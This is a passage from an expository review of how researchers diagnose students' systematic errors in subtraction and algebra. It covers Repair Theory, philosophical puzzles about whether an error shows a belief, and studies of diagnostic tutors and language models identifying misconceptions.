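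They called this problem tailorability, meaning how easily a researcher can adjust a theory to fit whatever data turn up. They tried to design the theory so that any adjustment made to explain one bug would also change its other predictions. For example, some children subtract the leftmost digit in the bottom row from every remaining digit above it, and answer 7654 − 31 with 4323. To generate this bug, the theory needs a repair in which a child who finds a blank uses the digit to its right instead. But repairs are independent of impasses, so the theory then also predicts that a child who can't take one from a zero will try the digit to its right. That means taking one from the column that needs more, which nobody had seen a child do. Whoever adds the repair has to accept both predictions or find a critic that rules out the second, and the critic will in turn affect other predictions.

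For the same reason, they would not assume that some children lack a critic that others have. That assumption would let a researcher turn off the critic for gaps to allow the real bug 3_6 and turn it on again to block the absurd 2_6. They thought the assumption might be acceptable if a theory of learning could explain when children acquire each critic.

VanLehn later described a more general form of this problem. Many computer models of thinking need a researcher to supply a program for each task, and a small change to the program can change the model's predictions completely. If the model then fits the data, the fit may be due to the program rather than the model. His later work used Sierra, a program that learned subtraction from a sequence of lessons and took about a week of computer time per run. Anyone can check what lessons the pupils had, so the researcher has less freedom to choose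 inputs that make the model fit.

Young and O'Shea (1981) offered a simpler theory without impasses or repairs. On more than 1,500 sums by ten-year-olds, deleting and adding rules accounted for about two-thirds of the errors not caused by wrong number facts. This figure isn't directly comparable with Brown and VanLehn's 24 percent, because Young and O'Shea counted errors, while Brown and VanLehn counted kinds of bug, most of them rare. Brown and VanLehn objected that Young and O'Shea had to pick each change carefully, since most rule changes would produce bugs that no child has.

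### Other reasons for inconsistent answers

A pupil can seem to switch bugs without changing anything. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives the example of a pupil who answers 306 − 138 with 78 instead of 168, by skipping the zero and taking one from the 3 twice. The same pupil answers 34 − 14 with 24 and 251 − 47 with 244. These two sums don't involve borrowing from a zero, but they contain columns with two equal digits, where the pupil writes the digit instead of 0. The pupil has a compound bug, two or more bugs held at the same time, and each sum shows whichever of them it triggers.

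Repeating a sum helps distinguish the two explanations. A pupil with a compound bug should give the same answer each time, while a pupil who switches repairs may not. The test is less reliable if one bug hides another, because a slip can then expose the hidden bug.

Repair Theory may also help explain which bugs combine into compound bugs. If children acquired bugs independently, the most common bugs would also be the most common in combinations. Borrowing from zero is much more common alone than skipping over the zero, but among children who also have the bug 0 − N = N, skipping over the zero is more common. Brown and VanLehn suggested that a child who discovers that one can't take 1 from a zero may overgeneralise and decide that one can't borrow for a zero either. Both impasses would then have the same origin. They offered this explanation only after seeing the pattern, so the pattern is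 weak evidence for it.

Pupils may also know several methods and choose between them. Sleeman (1984), in *Mis-generalization*, reports that pupils used several methods on algebra problems of the same type. This could look just like tinkering, but under Repair Theory, all the methods must be ways past the same impasse, whereas a pupil who already knows several methods could have learnt them anywhere.

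Brown and VanLehn hoped that timing might show whether a child was inventing a repair or using a method they already knew. If inventing a repair takes effort, the child should pause longer at an impasse when inventing one. They built equipment to record pupils' work step by step. VanLehn later found the timings rather uninteresting, because children also pause when they forget a number fact and have to count.

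In algebra, the evidence for stable bugs is weaker than in subtraction. Sleeman tested 24 fourteen-year-olds with the Leeds Modelling System, then gave them a written test and interviews about four months later. The interviews revealed misunderstandings that the program had missed. Some pupils were trying different numbers for *x* until the equation balanced. Such a pupil may have no mal-rule, but a program that can only choose among mal-rules could still find one that fits the answers. This is a poor test of stability, because pupils could have learnt or forgotten a good deal in four months and may work differently on paper and at a computer.

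Payne and Squibb (1990), in *Algebra Mal-rules and Cognitive Accounts of Error*, also found that pupils applied mal-rules inconsistently. A mal-rule that explained a pupil's error on one equation often failed to predict what the same pupil did on a similar one. This counts against treating the mal-rule as a fixed part of the pupil's knowledge, but it does not show that impasses cause the inconsistency, since slips and competing methods would also produce it.

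*Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra*, a 1992 report from the Educational Testing Service, compares diagnosing students' errors as specific bugs with diagnosing them by rule space, a method that uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers. Many of the bugs were unstable, and the stable ones tended to be rare. The rule space diagnoses were more stable. We would expect this if students kept the same gaps and varied their repairs. But rule space diagnoses are also coarser, and a coarser description changes less often whatever the cause, just as a person's country of residence changes less often than their address.

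### Finding what stays the same

A careless child can write almost any digit, but a child who switches between repairs should write only the few answers that the possible repairs produce. For 207 − 169, VanLehn lists four bugs that come from not knowing how to borrow from zero, and they give 40, 42, 48 and 58. The theory predicts that a child might write 42 one day and 58 the next, but not 31 and then 75.

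The pupil who showed all three repairs on one test can illustrate how much this matters. Leave out the four slips, and suppose as before that children give the answer their procedure produces 90 percent of the time, and any particular other answer 1 percent of the time. If the pupil had Always-Borrow-Left throughout, the seven answers that match it each have a probability of 0.9 and the other five each have a probability of 0.01:

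0.9⁷ × 0.01⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹

Now suppose that the pupil chose one of the three repairs at random for each sum. Every answer then has a probability of (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.307:

0.307¹² ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷

The answers are about 14,000 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the fixed-bug hypothesis, even though the second gives no single answer a high probability. The fixed-bug hypothesis does better with a slip rate of five in twelve, but the answers are still about 240 times as probable if the pupil was choosing repairs. A program that considered only fixed bugs would report that the pupil had Always-Borrow-Left and was extremely careless, and it would count the two sums the pupil got right as evidence of carelessness.

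In such cases, the pupil's errors change, but the underlying gap that leads to them does not. A model that assumes a fixed bug wrongly treats the changes as noise. This is another case of misspecification, so more sums would not correct the mistake. DEBUGGY instead gave tinkering pupils no diagnosis. Brown and VanLehn found a few of these pupils by checking a small part of the data by hand, so some of the pupils whom these programs could not diagnose were probably more systematic than they seemed.

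For teaching, the gap may be more useful to know than the bug. The third-grader who made two different errors with zeros needs one lesson on borrowing from a zero, and a teacher who treated each error separately might never give it. But the gap is harder to infer, since different gaps can lead to the same answer. A child who gives up on 438 − 162 after writing 6 may not know about borrowing, or may have taken one from the 4 in their head and forgotten to add the ten. A teacher could tell which only from a problem on which the child tries a different repair.

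## Whether a reproduced error shows a belief

Suppose a diagnostician has allowed for slips and for changing repairs, and has found one faulty rule that gives every answer on a child's test. It is tempting to conclude that the child believes something false about subtraction. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The rule reproduces the child's answers.
2. So the child follows the rule.
3. So the child believes that the rule is correct.

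A rule here is an observer's description, and it is accurate if it gives the same answers as the child. A procedure is whatever the child does to get from the sum to the answer. A belief is something the child takes to be true, and it should affect what the child says, expects and objects to, as well as what the child writes. An accurate rule can differ from the procedure the child uses, and the child can use a procedure without believing it is correct.

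Sometimes a reproduced error does show a belief. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old who worked through a course mostly alone, while an aide marked his tests against a key. Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 429/100 became 5.29. He gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and saw nothing wrong with that. His teacher, who saw his test scores, thought he was one of her best pupils. His belief in his rules became clear only in interviews, where he could explain his methods and did not change them under pressure.

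### From the rule to the procedure

The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished in 1970 between rules that merely fit behaviour and rules that guide it. Many subtraction bugs may merely fit children's behaviour. For example, a child who writes 206 for 305 − 109 fits a bug called Stops-Borrow-At-Zero, which adds ten to the 5 without taking one away anywhere. But *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) explains the same answer as a repair by a child who is stuck at the zero and may choose a different repair on the next sum.

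On this account, the bug is not part of the child's procedure. VanLehn calls the apparent rule a "surface procedure" that "exists only in the eye of the observer". The answer 206 is still good evidence that the child can't borrow from zero, but much weaker evidence that the child has a rule for what to do instead.

Asking people to explain themselves helps, but explanations can be ambiguous too. In *Diagnosing Students' Misconceptions in Causal Models*, Stevens, Collins and Goldin (1978) gave eight people 32 questions about the causes of heavy rainfall. Six thought that air cools by touching something cold, such as a mountain, but the cooling that matters happens when air rises and expands. One woman wrote that cold air masses hitting warm ones cause condensation, which looks like the same mistake.

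But she also wrote that air warming up causes rainfall and that tropical winds warm the air. From these answers, Stevens and colleagues concluded that she most likely had two different misconceptions: that cold air warms up on contact with warm air, and that this warming causes condensation. A tutor who read only her first answer would probably have corrected a belief she did not hold.

### From the procedure to the belief

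When Brown and VanLehn introduced Repair Theory in 1980, they wrote that bugs seem to be "complex, intentional actions reflecting mistaken beliefs about the skill". Their main reason was that a bug had to reproduce a student's answers on a whole test, which was unlikely to happen by chance.

This is a good argument that the child means to do what the rule describes. A child who takes 3 from 9 in column after column is not doing it by accident. But people often act on purpose without believing they are right, as when a traveller guesses at a word in a foreign language. Repair Theory describes children who get stuck and improvise, and some of them probably suspect that their answer is wrong.

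It is easy to imagine a belief behind some bugs. Young and O'Shea suggested that a child who borrows in every column may have come to think borrowing is an essential part of subtraction after a run of examples that all required it. Brown and VanLehn called such explanations "bug stories". But another child might borrow every time only because that was the first thing the teacher did, without having any opinion about whether it was essential.

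By 1985 VanLehn was describing bugs as only a notation for systematic errors. He had also come to think that most pupils know the steps of arithmetic without knowing what the steps are for. He compared them to a novice cook who can follow a recipe for gravy. The novice and an expert normally make the same gravy, but only the expert knows that the flour is there to thicken it, and so can use cornstarch when the flour runs out or work out why the gravy is lumpy.

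VanLehn tested for the second kind of knowledge by giving five adults who were competent at arithmetic nine tasks that required them to redesign a procedure. An easy task was to add from left to right. A harder one was to invent another way of borrowing, in which 53 − 26 is solved by adding one to the 2 instead of taking one from the 5. One adult could do none of the tasks, and the other four could do some. If adults can subtract correctly without knowing why borrowing works, their answers don't show that they have a correct belief about it, and a child's wrong answers don't necessarily show a false belief either.

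The test had only five adult subjects, and VanLehn called the results equivocal. He thought it too hard for young children, so his evidence about them is indirect. A child who understood borrowing and met 604 − 217 for the first time could work out that the next place to borrow from is the hundreds, but many children improvise something else. VanLehn admits that these children might understand borrowing but be unwilling to use what they know. The claim that arithmetic is meaningless to most pupils also suited his research, as he says openly, because it let him study a complex skill without modelling everything else children know.

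Bugs are much better evidence for pupils' beliefs about what to write than for their beliefs about numbers. Some pupils borrow whenever the two digits in a column are equal, and so write 410 for 75 − 25. VanLehn traces this to textbooks that rarely show such columns, which leaves pupils to guess whether equal digits call for borrowing. A pupil who writes 410 is probably not thinking about quantities, since the answer is more than five times the number they started with. But the same pupil may sincerely believe that you should borrow unless the upper digit is larger.

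A student's test answers can reflect beliefs about the marking rather than about the mathematics. Benny knew that 2/4 and 1/2 were the same, but he consistently wrote 1/2 because he correctly believed that the key accepted nothing else. He called finding the answers "a wild goose chase". A program that saw only his papers might conclude that he thought 2/4 was wrong.

### Errors that break a principle

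Langley and colleagues proposed a way to look for misconceptions that does not rely on identifying bugs. They assumed that understanding a subject means knowing its principles, and that an error due to a misconception violates one of them. They took one principle of subtraction, compensation, from the psychologist Lauren Resnick. It requires that whatever a child adds to one part of a number be taken from another part. A child who adds ten to the units without taking one from the tens violates this principle.

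Their method searches for a sequence of steps that leads to the child's answer while breaking as few principles as possible. It needs neither a library of bugs nor a model of the correct procedure. But two explanations can still tie. For example, two bugs produce 61 − 26 = 45, and each breaks one principle. The child may have borrowed without taking one away from the tens column, which breaks compensation, or may have taken 1 from 6 in the units column, which breaks the principle that the lower number is subtracted from the upper one.

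A child who has never heard of compensation will break the principle just as often as a child who rejects it, so a violation shows that the child lacks the principle but not that the child holds a false belief in its place. Langley and colleagues wrote that their view of understanding had "virtually no basis" beyond the common use of principles in subjects such as mathematics. They also cited experimental evidence from Resnick and Omanson against the idea that misconceptions cause bugs, but did not think it strong enough to abandon the idea.

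The proposal was still useful for teaching. Ohlsson (2015) describes how it led to computer tutors that store correct knowledge as a set of constraints and respond when a pupil violates one. Such a tutor needs no model of the faulty procedure, so it can tell a pupil that the ten has to come from somewhere without determining whether the pupil believed otherwise.

### Naive theories or fragments

Arithmetic may be an unusually bad place to look for beliefs. Children learn written subtraction from a teacher, but they have pushed, dropped and thrown things for years before anyone teaches them physics. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that people build naive theories of motion from this experience. A common one is that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, note that researchers have attributed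 errors about pendulums, tossed coins and orbiting rockets to this one idea, and that McCloskey described such theories as "very strongly held".

Andrea diSessa, by contrast, thought that untaught ideas about physics come in many small pieces, such as the idea that more effort gives more result, and that different situations bring different pieces to mind. On this view, a student who gives a wrong answer about a coin may have no general belief about force. The student may have put the answer together on the spot, and a slightly different question might have led to a different answer.

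Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou produced the best-known evidence that children hold coherent theories in 2002. They showed 105 Greek children drawings of stones, some standing still and others falling or being pushed, and asked about the forces on them. Almost nine in ten gave answers that fitted one of a few meanings of "force". Some of the youngest thought force was something inside big or heavy objects, even at rest.

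diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, repeated a version of this study with American students and found much less consistency. They also argued that neither "coherent" nor "fragmented" had a clear definition. A child who gives the same kind of answer about ten drawings of stones has passed a narrower test than one who also does so about bicycles and magnets, and researchers had not agreed how wide the test should be.

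Later results do not clearly favour either side. Clark et al. (2014), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, report that the consistency of students' explanations had varied substantially across a series of studies in different countries. In their own study, consistency did not differ between students in two Turkish cities, but it did differ by grade level and academic major. Neither view in its pure form predicts this variation. Coherence may depend on the student and the topic, in which case a diagnostician has to check for it each time.

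One way to check is to change the situation and see whether the error persists. *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* argues that the two views predict different behaviour, so experiments could decide between them. If a student has a theory, the same mistake should turn up in problems that look different. Benny's mistake did not, since he said that 2 + .3 was .5, but that the same sum gave 2 3/10 with fractions and 2.3 with pictures. His rules were stable within each format, but he had no single belief about how much 2 and three tenths make.

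People can also withdraw a mistaken statement very quickly. In a class he taught, diSessa asked graduate students who had not studied physics what holds up a bicycle's frame. They usually said at first that the spokes under the hub support it, as the lower books in a pile support the top one. Many took this back as soon as someone pointed out that those spokes are under tension and so pull the hub down. Smith and colleagues tell the story to show that beginners can reason abstractly. It also shows that a first answer may reveal little, because a questioner who stopped there would have recorded a misconception about spokes.

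### Quus, and the disposition to make mistakes

So far the remedy for an ambiguous answer has been more evidence, such as another sum, an interview or a new situation. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that in one respect no amount of evidence about a person's behaviour would be enough. He started from Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of a pupil who learns to continue the series 0, 2, 4, 6. Ginsborg (2020) retells it in *Wittgenstein on Going On*. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers, "Yes! Isn't it right?"

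In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke turns this into a problem about addition. He defines a function called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If someone has never added a number as large as 57, every sum they have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. When they now work out 68 + 57, they say 125. A sceptic replies that they have always meant quus by "plus", so the answer should be 5. Nothing in their past answers proves the sceptic wrong.

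The obvious response is that the person would have said 125 if asked, and that what they mean depends on their dispositions, including how they would answer sums they have never seen. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite, while addition covers numbers too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. Some forget to carry, for example, which is the kind of error that studies of bugs describe.

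The boy who wrote 3191 for 2975 + 1828 had written down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. He was disposed to answer every such sum this way. If his dispositions settle what he means by "+", then he means a strange function for which 3191 is the right answer, and he has never made a mistake. To say that he means addition and gets it wrong, we need a standard that his dispositions do not supply. Diagnosticians used the answer key as that standard. A mathematical version of the same problem arises for goals, which a person's behaviour alone does not determine.

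In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), Simon Blackburn replied that Kripke had considered too few dispositions. People who mean addition by "plus" also check their answers, and withdraw an answer when a recount gives a different one. On this view, a mistake is an answer the person would withdraw after checking by their own methods.

A person's own dispositions are a good guide to which errors are slips. A child who writes 5 for 13 − 7 will usually change it after counting again, which shows that the 5 was a mistake by the child's own standards. Dispositions work less well for bugs, because someone with a bug may check the work and stand by it, as Benny did. Kripke had anticipated that some people will repeat an error however often they check, and that it is hard to rule them out by requiring ideal conditions without first saying which function they should be computing.

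Benny might still count as mistaken by his own standards, because he did not think the rules were his to choose. He said somebody very smart had invented them and it would be wrong to make up one's own. If he meant to follow the same rules as everyone else, he failed. But he also said he did not care what was in the answer key, and his dispositions do not settle which attitude should count for more.

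### Assuming that people are mostly right

Donald Davidson argued that what people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so a listener who knows neither has to work out both at once. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines watching a ketch sail past while a companion admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. The remark alone doesn't show whether the companion has misjudged the position of the mast or uses the word "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

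Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The listener assumes that the speaker is mostly right, by the listener's own standards, about the things they are both in a position to know. With beliefs roughly fixed, the listener can work out the meanings and then identify particular errors. Davidson thought charity was necessary because, if a listener allowed that a speaker might be wrong about nearly everything, any sentence could mean anything, and the listener would have no reason to attribute one belief to the speaker over another.

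A child who writes 63 − 29 = 46 presents the same choice. The child may mean subtraction by the minus sign and have a false belief about how to do it. Or the child may use the sign for a different operation, taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, for which 46 is correct. Both readings predict the same answer to every written problem, so an interpreter can choose between them only by using a prior. The principle of charity provides one, but an interpreter who applies it only to the worksheet will favour the second reading, because it makes all the child's answers correct.

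The assumption causes a problem here because the more systematic an error is, the easier it is for a charitable interpreter to explain away, and diagnosticians are trying to find systematic errors. A consistent bug always defines an operation for which the child's answers are correct. For example, an interpreter could read Benny's decimals as a private notation for the sum of two numbers, in which 4/11 = 1.5 is true. If a child wrote digits almost at random, no one could describe an operation that would make the answers true.

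Davidson would apply charity to everything the child says and does. Suppose the child has 63 sweets, gives away 29, counts 34 left and agrees that this was a "take away" problem. On the second reading, the child must now be wrong about sweets, or about how "take away" relates to the minus sign. A simpler explanation is that the child means subtraction and does it badly on paper. Similarly, the boy who wrote 3191 was working out the length of a family's journey, which is good reason to think he was trying to add.

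This remedy requires a large area in which the person is right and uses the same words. Children's arithmetic has sweets, money and distances, but there is much less for "force". A child who says that a heavy stone lying on the ground has a force inside it may have a false theory of physics, or may be using "force" to mean something like weight or strength, in which case the child is not far wrong. Ioannides and Vosniadou described their results as changes in the meaning of force, while other researchers would call the same answers misconceptions. The children's answers about stones fit both descriptions.

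## How accurate diagnoses are and whether they help teaching

A teacher planning a lesson may not care whether a child has a false theory of force or just uses the word in an unusual way, as long as the diagnosis is good enough to act on. We can judge a diagnosis by whether it predicts the child's next answers, whether it agrees with an expert's opinion or the child's own account, or whether it leads to better teaching than the child would have had without it.

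An accurate diagnosis does not always help teaching. The diagnosis that a child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column may predict all of the child's answers, but it makes no difference if the teacher was going to teach borrowing anyway. A successful lesson also does not prove that the diagnosis was right, because a reminder to take one from the tens column may help a child who only made a careless mistake.

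### Predictions, experts and pupils

The most direct test of a diagnosis is whether it predicts the pupil's later answers, because those answers can show that it was wrong. The results are mixed. VanLehn's pupils who kept one bug throughout a test often still had it two days later, but the mal-rules that Payne and Squibb studied often failed to predict a pupil's answer to the next similar equation. A model can also predict well without naming any error. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997) report in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that knowledge tracing quite accurately predicted students' scores on later tests they took without the tutor's help.

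More often, researchers compare a diagnosis with an expert's, but experts may describe the same student differently. In *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities*, Moore and Sleeman (1988) asked two researchers to read the same records of students using PIXIE, an algebra tutor. One wrote that a student had "some difficulty understanding fractions", and the other that the student did not understand how to get from *ax* = *b* to *x* = *b*/*a*. These could be the same problem at two levels of detail, but a program's diagnosis that matched one description would not match the other.

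When a mal-rule in PIXIE's library produced a student's wrong answer, PIXIE also showed the student the working that the mal-rule implied and asked whether they had done something similar. Students often said no, even when the working was close to theirs. One student solved 7*x* = 3 × 2 by writing 7*x* = 6 and then *x* = 7/6. PIXIE showed the same lines with one extra step, 7*x*/7 = 7/6, and the student rejected them. Moore and Sleeman suspected that students objected to the extra detail or to a different style of simplifying, so a "no" was weak evidence against the diagnosis.

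On harder problems, PIXIE could reach the same wrong answer in up to twelve ways. A student's written working could narrow these down. For example, PIXIE's mal-rules gave at least three routes from 3*x* + 4 = 19 to *x* = 19, but a student who wrote 7*x* = 19 on the way had evidently added the 3 and the 4. If the working didn't show which route the student had taken, PIXIE offered up to three versions to choose from, which gave the student a lot to read.

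### How well language models name a misconception

Language models can suggest a misconception without anyone writing a procedure that reproduces the error. Most tests of this ability measure only how well a model agrees with experts. In 2024 a competition on the data science site Kaggle used Eedi's multiple-choice questions and asked entrants to identify the misconception that people had assigned to each wrong option. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, report that the task drew hundreds of teams, and that another study of language models on Eedi data found accuracy falling sharply as the list of possible misconceptions grew.

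Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, tested five small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 220 examples of errors in mathematics. For each one, the model had to choose from the same 55 misconceptions, so guessing would be right less than 2 percent of the time. They also tested whether the models could tell that a student had made a mistake at all, using tutoring conversations from a dataset called MathDial. The table gives each model's best result at naming the misconception, and its F1 score for detecting mistakes, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms:

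| Model | Detecting a mistake (F1) | Naming the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.492 | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.473 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.438 | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 33.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.345 | 47.7% |

The model that was best at detecting mistakes was the worst at naming misconceptions, and the model that was worst at detecting mistakes came second at naming misconceptions. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but teachers should not assume that a program that marks work reliably can also explain the errors in it.

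None of the five models was good at detecting mistakes. Three-quarters of the MathDial answers were correct, so calling every answer correct would have been right 75 percent of the time. The most accurate model, Mistral, was right 63 percent of the time. When Lee and colleagues let the models see the whole conversation, the average share of answers they called wrong rose from 56 to 80 percent, and all five scored worse. The same change raised all five models' scores on two other datasets, but those contained only wrong answers, so a model could improve its score just by calling more answers wrong.

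Some of the shortfall in naming misconceptions may be unavoidable, because a single wrong answer can fit several of them. The rest may be due to the models' small size. Much stronger models were available by late 2026, so the 54.5 percent figure for small open models is not a limit on what language models can do.

### Misconceptions behind correct answers

The competition and the 55-way test both started from wrong answers. But pupils with a misconception also get some questions right, as a child with the smaller-from-larger bug does on 54 − 31. Imran and Bulathwela looked for such cases in 20,964 responses that pupils on Eedi gave to 15 questions. The pupils had explained their answers, and expert raters had judged the reasoning. They found 343 responses, or just under 2 percent, with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

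Two questions accounted for 71 percent of these. One was (−8) − (−5). Some pupils subtracted 5 from 8 and made the answer negative because the question has negatives in it. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same reasoning would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. The other question asked for *A* in *A*/10 = 9/15, where pupils could get 6 from 9 − 3 without thinking about proportion. Both questions test a procedure, but the other procedural questions were no more likely to hide a misconception than conceptual ones. The particular numbers caused the problem, so question writers can often avoid it by trying out the common errors first.

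Imran and Bulathwela then tested whether models could spot the faulty reasoning, using 61 of these responses that they had kept out of training. They estimated how often each model accepted sound reasoning from a separate sample of 500 responses:

| Model | Faulty reasoning detected | Sound reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, trained on Eedi responses | 57% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 94% |
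| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 55% |

T5 distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but it seems to have relied too much on the answer, which influenced its output more than the pupil's explanation did when it missed a misconception. The two Llama models detected about as many misconceptions as Gemini, but only by also flagging a great deal of sound reasoning. More reasoning time made Gemini's overall performance slightly worse.

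With only 61 cases, Gemini's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 91 percent. Even with a rate of 84 percent, Gemini would not work well as a screening tool, because the misconceptions are rare. Among 1,000 responses, about 16 would reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Gemini would detect 13 of them and wrongly flag nearly 60 others, so only about one in five flagged pupils would have a misconception. Imran and Bulathwela suggest asking flagged pupils a follow-up question. (−5) − (−8) would be a suitable follow-up to the first of the two troublesome questions.

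### Does teaching aimed at the error work better?

The best-known trials of diagnosis in teaching found that diagnosing errors made no difference. In 1989, Sleeman and four colleagues published three studies of high-school algebra students. Some students had a tutor who identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong (model-based remediation). Others had a tutor who ignored the error and explained the correct method again (reteaching). A control group had neither. Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, reports that the two kinds of teaching worked equally well, and both worked better than none. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that for teaching that is mostly about rules and procedures, a conventional program would do as well as one that diagnoses errors.

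According to Corbett and colleagues, this result helped end the early enthusiasm for diagnosing misconceptions, as did the finding that lasting misconceptions were less common than researchers had assumed. If a student improvises a different repair each time, a lesson about an earlier one may not help.

Nicolson got a different result with SUMIT, an arithmetic program he could run with or without its diagnostic messages. He divided a class of nine-year-olds into two groups with similar scores on a written subtraction test. His chart of individual results shows eleven children in each group. Every child then used the program alone for two half-hour sessions and took a second written test.

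In both versions, a wrong digit set off a warning tone, and the child could not go on until the digit was corrected. The diagnostic version also gave a short message about the likely bug. A child who forgot to carry, for example, was told to remember the 1 carried from the units. The other version gave the message "Bad luck, please try again", and normally explained the correct method only after three errors on the same sum.

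Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations in the diagnostic group and by 0.30 in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the diagnostic group got rid of significantly more bugs. Most of the benefit went to a few children who had started with low scores, including one who went from 5 out of 30 to full marks. Nicolson stressed that this was one small study in one school, and that practising with SUMIT mattered more than the diagnosis.

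He also thought his test was fairer than the algebra studies, because only the diagnosis differed between his two groups. But a message such as "remember to add in the carry" also told the child what to do next, while a child who read "Bad luck" might have to fail twice more before getting any help. The benefit could therefore have come from quicker instruction rather than from knowing the cause of the error. Diagnosis was also easier for SUMIT than for programs that see only a final answer, since it checked every digit as the child typed it.

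Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths ran a larger trial with adults for *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (2016). They recruited 200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and 164 finished. In the first session, each person solved 24 equations, and an algorithm used their steps to estimate how well they had mastered several algebra skills. In the second session, half the participants were meant to work on their weakest skill and the others on a skill chosen at random from five. Everyone watched a short video about the skill, did twelve practice problems on it and then solved twelve general ones. In the third session, they solved another 24 equations.

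The average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6 out of 24, with no reliable difference between the two groups. To find out why, Rafferty and colleagues checked which skills people had mastered at the start. About 35 percent had mastered all five, so no lesson addressed a real gap. Another 14 percent had mastered none, so any lesson would address one. Only the remaining 51 percent had both strengths and weaknesses, and among them the targeted lessons raised scores by 5.3 problems and the random lessons by 3.0.

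This comparison is still randomized, because the algorithm had assessed everyone before the lessons and chance determined which kind each person got. It may understate the benefit of a good diagnosis, since someone who hadn't mastered two of the five skills would have a 40 percent chance of getting a random lesson on one of them. However, the researchers only looked at this subgroup after finding no overall difference. When they used a slightly stricter definition of mastery, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was no longer significant. If targeting adds 2.3 problems for half the participants and nothing for the rest, the average benefit is only about 1.2 problems, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

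### How much detail a tutor can use

In 1990 the computer scientist John Self argued that a tutor needs to model a student only in as much detail as it can act on. As *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model* (2010) summarises his reasoning, a tutor can build a useful model of what a student knows, though not a complete and correct one, so it should avoid guessing and should not diagnose problems it cannot treat. If a tutor has only one lesson on borrowing, for example, it gains nothing by working out which of several borrowing bugs a child has.

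Even when a tutor has different lessons for different misconceptions, a diagnosis has to be accurate enough to justify using them. Suppose that reteaching the correct method works with probability *r*. A lesson aimed at a particular misconception works with probability *t* if the pupil has that misconception, and *w* if the pupil has a different one. If the diagnosis is right with probability *a*, the targeted lesson works with probability *at* + (1 − *a*)*w*. As long as *t* is greater than *w*, this is better than reteaching only if

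*a* > (*r* − *w*) / (*t* − *w*)

With the invented values *r* = 0.6, *t* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.3, the diagnosis has to be right more than 75 percent of the time for targeted lessons to beat reteaching. At 54.5 percent accuracy, the best in Lee and colleagues' test, targeted lessons would work 52 percent of the time, so the tutor would do better to reteach. If the targeted lesson were hardly better than reteaching, with *t* = 0.62, the diagnosis would have to be right 94 percent of the time.

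The last case suggests a reply to the sceptics, that the early trials used weak remedies. PIXIE's messages show how little a diagnosis might change what a student was told. When a student went from 7*x* = 4 to *x* = 4, the model-based version said this was wrong and that the student should divide both sides by the coefficient, not just one. It then worked through the whole problem correctly. The reteaching version gave only the same worked solution. Neither version explained why both sides have to be divided, or gave the student a problem in which dividing only one side would give an obviously absurd result.

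Such a small difference would be hard to detect even if it were real. If reteaching worked for 60 percent of students and the extra lines raised this to 62 percent, a trial would need over nine thousand students in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding the difference. Nicolson objected instead that the model-based teaching in the algebra studies took too long and left less time for reteaching. The trials tested a diagnosis and a remedy together, so finding no benefit does not show which of them failed.

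Better remedies do seem to help. Corbett and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Jean McKendree in which carefully written messages about particular bugs improved learning, but they doubt that writing such messages is generally worth the effort. *SMART* (Shute, 1995) lists studies on both sides and calls the evidence equivocal, partly because researchers had mostly built models of students without testing whether they helped. By Corbett and colleagues' count, only about one in forty papers at two 1990s conferences on intelligent tutoring compared a program with another way of learning.

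Meanwhile, Corbett and colleagues' own tutoring programs did well without looking for misconceptions. The programs checked each step a student took, gave advice on request and kept setting problems until the student had probably mastered each skill. In several studies with the same curriculum, students who used such tutors scored about one standard deviation higher than students who did not. This supports Self, but a tutor can skip the diagnosis only because it has a correct method to reteach, and people inferring someone else's goals have no equivalent.

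Language models could weaken the objection about cost, since they can write a new explanation for every student. Lee and colleagues tested whether their five small models used a diagnosis when tutoring. GPT-5-mini played the students, each with a given misconception, and tried a new problem after each conversation. The simulated students succeeded after 76.6 percent of conversations in which the tutor had the right diagnosis, 78.5 percent of those in which it had none, and 80.8 percent of those in which the researchers had deliberately given it a wrong one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

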